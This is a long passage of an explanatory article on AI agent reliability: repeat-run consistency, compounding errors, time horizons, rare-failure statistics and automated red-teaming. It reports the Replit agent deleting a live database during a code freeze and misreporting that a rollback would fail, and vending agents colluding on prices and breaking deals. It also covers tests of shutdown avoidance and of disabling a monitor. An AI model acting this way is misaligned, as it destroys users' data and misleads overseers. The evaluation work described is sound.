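Ambiguous wording mattered more. One OSWorld instruction is "Make Times New Roman the default Font". GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, but the grader checked the setting for all future documents. Another instruction calls for a "note" on a slide. Kimi added a comment, but the grader checked for speaker notes. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite all 361 instructions to include whatever the grader checked, then corrected 25 by hand because the new version made the task impossible or gave away the answer. In a separate experiment, they kept the original wording and let the agent try again after a failure, up to five times. The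 agent received either a bare notice that it had failed or a short explanation from a simulated user.

For the last cause, variation in planning, the researchers went back to the clarified instructions. A model compared an agent's successful and failed runs of a task, then wrote advice and a plan for the next runs of the same task. They repeated this process once to refine the plan.

| Share of tasks solved in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
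|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Original, with retries after a bare notice of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Original, with retries after an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, with a refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

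Clarified wording helped GPT-5 most. It also made Claude more consistent, but Kimi mainly gained occasional successes, and its chance of passing twice more after one pass stayed at about 70%. Kimi did far better when someone explained its mistake. Plans from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude slightly worse. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this is because Claude often solves tasks with code, making changes that the model reviewing its runs can't see in the screenshots.

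These gains are probably larger than a real team would get. The clarified instructions, the notices of failure and the explanations all drew on the grader's own criteria. That is fair when the criteria match what a user wanted, since a real user would know which default font they meant. It is less fair when the grader is wrong, as in a task that asks for the addresses of five self-service machines but, because of a programming error, has a grader that accepts only three. The "clarified" version asks for three, and the success rate went from zero to three out of three. Anthropic advises making everything the grader checks clear in the task description, and says that a task no agent ever solves is more likely broken than hard. Some of the unreliability measured in OSWorld evidently comes from the test itself. The plans, by contrast, are limited because they came from several earlier, correctly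 graded runs of the same task. A company that runs the same report every Monday could collect such a record, but it would not help with a request the agent has never seen.

### Safety and the Replit database

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent scores 0.7 for consistency, 0.8 for predictability and 0.9 for robustness, which averages to 0.8, and that it behaves perfectly on 99% of tasks but does catastrophic damage on the rest. Their safety formula multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracts the result from 1, which gives this agent a safety score of 0.99. Including that score would raise the overall score to about 0.85, despite the catastrophic damage on 1% of tasks.

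The safety score can itself partly hide severe violations. It gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and a severe one a weight of 1, so one catastrophe in a hundred tasks scores the same as four minor violations. For this reason the researchers treat safety as a hard constraint, meaning that good results elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. These counts depend on how accurately GPT-4o identified and rated violations from the transcripts.

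The paper's leading example of such a failure is an accident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. According to Tom's Hardware, he complained about unrequested changes and invented data in the first week but still seemed positive on balance at the end of day 8. On day 9, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. In a post of 18 July, reproduced by The Stack, he wrote that Replit had gone "rogue during a code freeze and shutdown".

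The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data by hand anyway, and came to think that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about its recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data, and called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post that NDTV reproduces. He promised a refund and an investigation.

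Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning. An analysis of error severity would show that the agent sometimes takes irreversible actions, and tests with reworded prompts would show whether it still obeys the order to leave the database alone when the phrasing changes. The argument is plausible but made in hindsight. They did not test Replit's agent, and their rewording test measures whether the agent still completes its task, not whether it still obeys a prohibition. Five runs per task could also easily miss a deletion that happens once in several hundred sessions.

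According to Fortune, Replit began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation, Replit's main remedy, did not depend on measuring the agent, because an agent without access to the live database cannot destroy its data, however inconsistently it behaves. A team that has blocked the worst outcomes this way can tolerate more variation in the agent's other results.

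### Objections to measuring repeated success

Variation is often harmless. A coding agent that sometimes edits the login page first and sometimes the server code can produce the same correct result, but varying the order lowers its path-consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that exploring several paths may even help an agent get around obstacles and that a brainstorming tool should give different answers each time. They advise leaving path consistency out of the score where such flexibility is welcome. Path consistency matters more where an auditor has to follow what the agent did or an engineer has to undo it.

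Another complaint is that pass^k is too strict, because the score for any task with a success rate below 100% approaches zero as k grows, and many users can try again. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the same behaviour every time. A programmer whose agent writes a faulty patch can run the tests and ask for another. But retrying works only if somebody notices the failure and the first attempt did no lasting damage. In the OSWorld experiment, the agent received notice of its failure from the grader. A passenger whose agent confirms a booking that doesn't exist gets no such notice, and retrying would not have undone the deletion of Lemkin's database.

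An agent with an average success rate of 75% over a thousand equally common requests will fail about 250 customers whether its pass^3 is 42% or 75%, but the higher pass^3 can make those failures easier to manage. If they all involve one kind of request, such as refunds on split tickets, the company can send those requests to a person and let the agent handle the rest. If they occur at random, the company has to check everything or accept the losses. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar argument against the idea that agents will automatically become reliable as models improve. Unless they never fail, two equally accurate agents can need very different amounts of supervision.

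The robustness scores are the hardest to defend as general claims, because they depend on which disturbances the tester chose. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds disturbances and tool faults to repeated runs, because τ-bench measures only consistency, but it too covers only a selection. Renaming fields and reformatting dates had almost no effect on the Princeton agents, while a new wallpaper and a few other cosmetic changes lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on OSWorld by more than five points. These results do not conflict, since the agents, tasks and measures all differ. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what happens in deployment, where a company may restructure its whole database or replace one version of a tool with another. They also used only one harness per benchmark. A score near 1 on their format test is good evidence that an agent can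 read "2:00 PM" as well as "14:00:00", but weak evidence of how it will handle a database migration.

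## Longer tasks: how small error rates accumulate

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will pass a five-step smoke test about 95% of the time, but it will probably fail a 100-step job. If each step succeeds independently with probability q and the agent never repairs an error, it completes n steps with probability q^n. At q = 0.99, that is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100.

Real agents repair some of their errors. A coding agent that misspells a file name gets an error message and usually tries again. If it makes an error on one step in a hundred and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, so the effective success rate per step is 0.999.

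| Steps | No repair | Nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

An agent that can repair its mistakes can take on jobs ten times as long, but a single ten-step trial would rarely show whether an agent has this ability, since the agent would usually pass either way. Repair also depends on a sign that something went wrong. A misspelt file name produces an error message, while a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed and corrupt every later calculation that uses it.

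By the same formula, an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(q) steps. At q = 0.99, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps and an 80% chance of finishing 22. At q = 0.995, it has a 50% chance of finishing 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that a tiny gain in accuracy per step, hardly visible on a short benchmark, can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Similarly, a prompt edit that lowers accuracy per step from 99.5% to 99% halves the number of steps the agent can finish at any given success rate, but lowers its pass rate on a ten-step test only from about 95% to 90%.

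All of this assumes that the hundredth step is no more likely to fail than the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption.

### An experiment with a running total

A model can fail a long task because it makes a bad plan, lacks necessary knowledge, or carries out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the last of these, so they supplied the plan and the knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

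The first test covered seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so q^n with the starting value of q overestimated the chance of completing a run without a mistake.

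One possible cause was the growing length of the conversation. Another was what the researchers call self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes because its earlier ones are in the conversation. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models were less accurate than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose.

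Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they also got worse when it did. Sinha and colleagues suggest that earlier errors lead to more errors because language models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a conversation full of wrong totals plausibly continues with another wrong total.

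Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did not show the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations, or the models may have benefited from starting each turn afresh, since the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their previous answers. If the fresh start protects them, the protection may be weaker in ordinary agent work, because a coding agent on its eightieth step has to rely on what it found in the first ten.

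Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. When the researchers gave the models many words at once and required 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, handled over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. These are 2025 models and their successors may well do better, but the gap between answering directly and reasoning first is too large to be peculiar to one model.

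Instructions to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Removing all but the most recent turns from the context helped much more. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last total and the next word, but an agent halfway through a software repair may need something it read an hour ago.

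The experiment is harder than real work in that the model gets no sign that a total is wrong, while a real agent can run a program and read the error. It is also easier, because the model never has to choose what to do next. To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues went through another group's notes on failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, looked like self-conditioning. These figures are rough, because the researchers searched for agents that kept repeating their mistakes, and an agent may also do that when it can't find a better approach.

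### The half-life model

Real tasks do not divide neatly into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. It runs agents on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that relates success to human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long an agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

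Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's early results fit a constant failure rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing for every minute a human would need to do the task. This is q^n with minutes in place of steps. The success rate then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

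The model has only one parameter per agent, and it predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 was much further off. METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite of tasks, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes. METR's curve has only two parameters, so the two horizons determine all of it, and it can be set beside Ord's:

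| Human time for the task | Success predicted by the half-life model | Success on a curve through both METR estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Compared with the half-life model's predictions, the agent on METR's curve fails five-minute tasks about seven times as often and succeeds at very long tasks far more often. Length alone can't explain these differences, so some short tasks must contain something the agent cannot do, and some long ones must consist of work it does easily. METR's results for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, illustrate this more directly. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solves about a third, never solves another third, and sometimes solves the rest.

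Anyone writing a smoke test also faces a problem separate from error accumulation. An agent may pass one five-minute task every time the tester runs it and fail another five-minute task every time.

The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 may be low partly because the model did unusually well on long tasks. METR (2026) explains that its two-parameter curve cannot fit results on short and long tasks separately. A model that starts to solve more of the hardest tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks. METR's correction of a modelling mistake in March 2026 also lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Even if the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, the half-life model would still predict an 80% horizon of about 74 minutes.

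Other models show a gap in the same direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced time horizons, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with about three times under the half-life model. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours 9 minutes. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite, so the true ratio for Mythos Preview is unknown. An error at the long end of a fitted curve can also affect the 80% figure.

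METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to what it measures, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

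### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

If agents fail short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts, and long tasks less often, that suggests they become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord adopted this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up his earlier hypothesis. He relied on Gus Hamilton's analysis, which fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. For every model, the best fit was a falling rate.

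The failure rate can fall across a collection of tasks even when it doesn't fall on any single task, so this result may not contradict Sinha and colleagues, whose models made more mistakes as they went on. For example, an agent might attempt 100 tasks, of which half are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a 10% chance. In the first hour, 30 runs fail. Of the 70 that remain, 45 are on easy tasks, so about 17 fail in the second hour. The overall failure rate drops from 30% to 24%, although it stays constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

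*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of the kind METR fits can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Zhao argues that repeated runs can provide the missing information. If each task has its own constant failure rate, completing a 15-minute task four times in a row is exactly as hard as completing an hour-long task with the same rate. If short and long tasks also have a similar mix of rates, the horizon for four successes in a row should be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, which means the agents got through four short runs more easily than one long run of the same total length.

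This could mean that errors compound within a task, as they did in the experiment with running totals, or that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents minute for minute. METR's data can't be used to tell these explanations apart because they don't include the same task at two lengths.

Zhao's own estimates give no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model, and their evidence for a rising rate is mixed. On METR's original suite, they point to a rising rate for all five leading models. On the newer suite, they point to a rising rate for nine of the ten models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao uses only the tasks that METR timed by having people complete them. The work is a single-author preprint that depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. The more secure result is the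 negative one, that a time-horizon curve does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail after it has worked for an hour without failing.

The time a task takes a human is also only a rough guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rose steeply only for tasks longer than 30 minutes. Replacing a 3-minute smoke test with a 20-minute one may therefore not lower an agent's pass rate.

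The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the attempts in which people failed raises the horizons by 28–47% but hardly changes the rate at which they double. METR adds that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and that agents do worse on messy ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research task its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam is a critic of such forecasts, and the data come from one company. Still, a developer shouldn't rely on someone else's chart to judge whether an agent can do a four-hour job.

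### A simulated year with a vending machine

Few benchmarks run long enough to show how an agent behaves after thousands of steps. Vending-Bench, by the testing company Andon Labs, has an agent run a vending-machine business. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), a founder of the company, says the aim is to test whether an AI can keep a business operating rather than answer a question about how to run one.

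None of the agent's individual tasks is difficult. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep its machine in place. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, orders stock, fills the machine and sets prices, while demand varies with the season and the weather. Its score is the money it has after a simulated year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that this version added dishonest suppliers and unreliable deliveries, and that the headline score is the average of five runs. A run takes several thousand messages, far more than fit in the context window, so the harness removes older ones and the agent has to keep notes.

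In the first version, Backlund and Petersson found in 2025 that every model had some runs that went off course. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders they had placed, or got caught up in irrelevant problems, and they rarely recovered. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes its stock has arrived sends someone to fill the machine from an empty storeroom, then has to make sense of the result. The breakdowns showed no clear connection with when the context window filled up. That counts against the idea that agents failed because they ran out of room, and fits better with an early misunderstanding that later steps built on.

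Recent models generally keep the business going and make money. In August 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 manage competing vending machines for a simulated year and email each other under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had suggested.

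Agents still have a good deal of room to improve. When Andon Labs launched the second version, it calculated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year with one machine. The August balance is not directly comparable, because rivals on the same street take customers and push down prices. A low balance can mean that an agent lost track of what it was doing, or that it stayed coherent all year but chose dull products or paid too much for them, and someone has to read the transcript to tell which.

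### Causes that a short test does not exercise

A long run may fail for reasons that more care at each step would not fix. At least four kinds of failure depend on the run's length or on what happened earlier in it, and a tester can often trigger them without running the agent for several hours.

Errors accumulate as q^n describes, and the problem is worse if the agent continues from its own mistakes. A smoke test begins with no history, so the agent has no earlier mistakes to build on. Sinha and colleagues reached turn 100 directly by writing the first 99 turns themselves. A developer can do the same with an agent, for example by starting a trial with a transcript in which the agent has already edited the wrong file, to see whether it notices.

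When a context is too full, the model makes poor use of information that is still there. Information can also be removed from the context, for example when the harness shortens the conversation or through a fault such as the 2026 bug in Claude Code that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. A better model may cope with an overfull context, as the largest ones in the running-total experiment did, but it can't recall a customer's delivery address that the harness has deleted. To check for this kind of loss, a test has to continue past the point where the harness starts to cut, then ask for something from before that point.

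Two instructions can also be in the same prompt for months before they conflict. Suppose a refund agent must get the customer's confirmation before it pays and must close every case by the end of the day. In a short test, the simulated customer confirms at once, and the agent obeys both rules. The conflict appears only when a real customer hasn't replied by the deadline. The agent may then pay without confirmation or close the case without paying, even if it made no mistakes earlier. A longer version of the same test wouldn't reveal the conflict if the simulated customer always answers. The tester has to identify the two rules and write a test in which the customer doesn't reply in time.

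The last kind of failure is continuing to work after the task is finished. The formula q^n assumes that a job ends after n steps, but an agent has to recognise for itself when it is done, and some of the agents that Kohl and colleagues describe failed to do so. Extra steps cost money and may also undo the result, as when a coding agent fixes a bug and then keeps changing the code until it breaks again. Quick checks are particularly poor at catching this because they often stop the agent themselves, as the last check in *ADK Arena* did. A better test is to give the agent a task that is already complete and see whether it looks, reports that there is nothing to do, and changes nothing.

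## Rare inputs: what a run of passed tests can rule out

An agent can also fail on short tasks, but so rarely that a few tests miss the failure. If it fails in one run in 1,000, its chance of passing twenty tests in a row is 0.999^20, or about 98%. A team that sees twenty passes has learned almost nothing about whether such a failure exists.

The passes rule out high failure rates. An agent that fails half of its runs would pass twenty in a row about once in a million attempts. Statisticians usually set the cutoff at the failure rate p for which n straight passes would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For twenty passes, p is about 14%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all twenty tests.

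When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

| Straight passes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Daily failures at the upper bound, with 10,000 runs a day |
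|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 14% | 98% | 1,390 |
| 100 | 3% | 90% | 295 |
| 300 | 1% | 74% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 10 |

A single passing run rules out only agents that fail more than 95% of the time. It takes about 3,000 straight passes to rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000, and at that rate an agent handling 10,000 runs a day would still fail about ten times a day.

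*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies volume by failure rate as a first approximation of the number of failures. The result depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper compares three definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, while the broadest also covers gibberish and any answer that should have been a refusal.

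If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%, and the team needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.1%. If the team edits the prompt to fix the failure, it has a different agent, and strictly speaking the count restarts from zero.

The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as a cautious one can backfire. For example, if a new prompt has passed all twenty of its tests and the old one fails 5% of the time, a team that takes the 14% bound as the new prompt's failure rate will keep the old prompt. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely puts the new prompt's rate at 1 in 22, or 4.5%, while one that starts from the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts it at 2.4%.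 Because such neutral starting points can disagree, Winkler and colleagues recommend using what is already known, which for an agent could include the record of its earlier versions.

### Two conditions that demonstrations do not meet

This arithmetic requires independent trials, and it requires tests that come from the same population as real use.

Twenty wordings of one refund request are not independent tests. If the agent can handle one of them, it can probably handle the rest, so twenty passes provide little more evidence than one.

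The population matters because each kind of request has to appear in the tests about as often as in real use. Suppose 2% of customers have two accounts under one name, and the agent always opens the wrong one. A random sample of 20 real requests has a 33% chance of including one from such a customer, and a sample of 300 almost certainly includes one. A developer who writes the tests without thinking of these customers won't find the failure, however many tests they write.

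Demonstration inputs usually fail both conditions. The developer picks them because they show what the agent does well, and they tend to be variations on a few themes. Often the developer has also reworked the prompt until they all passed, which guarantees a clean final run whatever the agent's failure rate on other requests. The 14% bound then does not apply. A random sample of recorded traffic comes much closer to meeting the conditions, as long as users keep asking for similar things.

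### Unusual inputs and unlucky runs

An overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can arise in different ways, and the right test depends on which one is happening. One request in 1,000 may be of an unusual kind that the agent nearly always gets wrong, such as one involving a flight that lands on the calendar day before it takes off. Or every request, however ordinary, may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing.

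| Tests | Unusual input that nearly always fails | Ordinary inputs that each fail 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One run of a test written for the unusual input | Almost certain to find the failure | 0.1% chance |
| 20 ordinary inputs, one run each | No chance | 2% chance |
| 20 ordinary inputs, 150 runs each | No chance | 95% chance |
| 3,000 random real requests, one run each | 95% chance | 95% chance |

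A developer who can guess which unusual input triggers a failure needs only one test to find it, but finding a failure that can happen on any input requires repeated tests.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harmful behavior repeated requests can reveal. The researchers gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Each model answered every request once, always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 times with ordinary randomness. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

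| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Errors by the judge could inflate the right-hand column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. But the same judge flagged only 18% of requests for Olmo, so it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's harmless answers. Unless it misjudges Llama's answers much more often, most of the Llama result must be real. These are small chat models answering single questions, so the percentages do not carry over to agents.

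Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Each real input therefore has its own probability of failure, from almost zero to almost one, rather than falling neatly into one of two groups.

### Forecasting failures from the worst test inputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test set. In the main experiment, the failure was a model giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical or biological substance.

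They began by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, the share of the model's answers to that query that show the bad behaviour. The direct method is to sample many answers and count the bad ones. For most experiments, they instead calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes only one pass through the model. This calculation can show that a query has, say, a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure that nobody has yet seen.

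Jones and colleagues then converted each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that among the highest scores, log S is roughly a straight line, aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Finally, they extended the line. The worst of n deployment queries should be roughly as extreme as a one-in-n query, so they set S to 1/n and solved for the score, ψ = −(log n + b)/a. They then converted this score back to a probability to get the forecast.

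For example, suppose that a one-in-100 query has a failure probability of 10^−4 and a one-in-1,000 query has one of 10^−3. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a quarter. The forecast is then 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, for a one-in-10,000 query and about 2% for a one-in-100,000 query. A team that saw no failures in 1,000 single runs would still expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that fails about 2% of the time.

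The same line gives two other forecasts. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer when every query in the deployment runs once. It can be high even when each query is unlikely to fail. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, at least one failure is almost certain.

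To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. To forecast the worst query, they split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set. They also tested a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

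| Forecast | Average error of the line through the top ten | Average error of the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts were much better than the alternative but still rough, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, or 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were so low that even these misses were small in absolute terms. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for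 the normal distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Another experiment comes closer to prompt-driven agents because it varied the system prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each one, the model answered multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the evaluation set made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast for the worst prompt in deployment was off by an average of 14 percentage points. The questions were artificial, and the model chose answers from a list rather than taking actions.

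The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It also uses only ten scores, so an unusual evaluation set can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation set, because checking a forecast at the scale of billions of queries would cost too much.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on prompts from real users that were labeled "toxic". For all eleven models, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The models ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers found no trend with size.

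The forecast can fail even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably include none of them, while ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred. The fitted line then describes only the common prompts. The highest scores may also not follow a straight line. This could explain why the forecasts did worse here than in the original study, where a single set of instructions generated all the queries for a substance. Real users' prompts vary much more, so a small sample is more likely to miss the worst kind.

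Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. This training doesn't help a developer who can change only the model's prompt.

The number of runs required is another obstacle for agents. The calculation from a single pass works for a fixed sentence, but not for an outcome such as a wrong booking after thirty tool calls. Estimating such probabilities by running each of 1,000 inputs 100 times would take 100,000 runs. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed for chat models by using importance sampling, in which they alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts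 as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, and they report that such estimates also help predict the risk on unseen queries. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide.

### Automated search for failures

Developers can also search for bad inputs deliberately, and a model can do much of the work. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for this. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to pose as a hospital administrator and see whether a clinical assistant will disable the software that monitors it. An auditor model then writes the messages to the target model and invents the tools and their results. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model scores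 the transcripts on 36 dimensions so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

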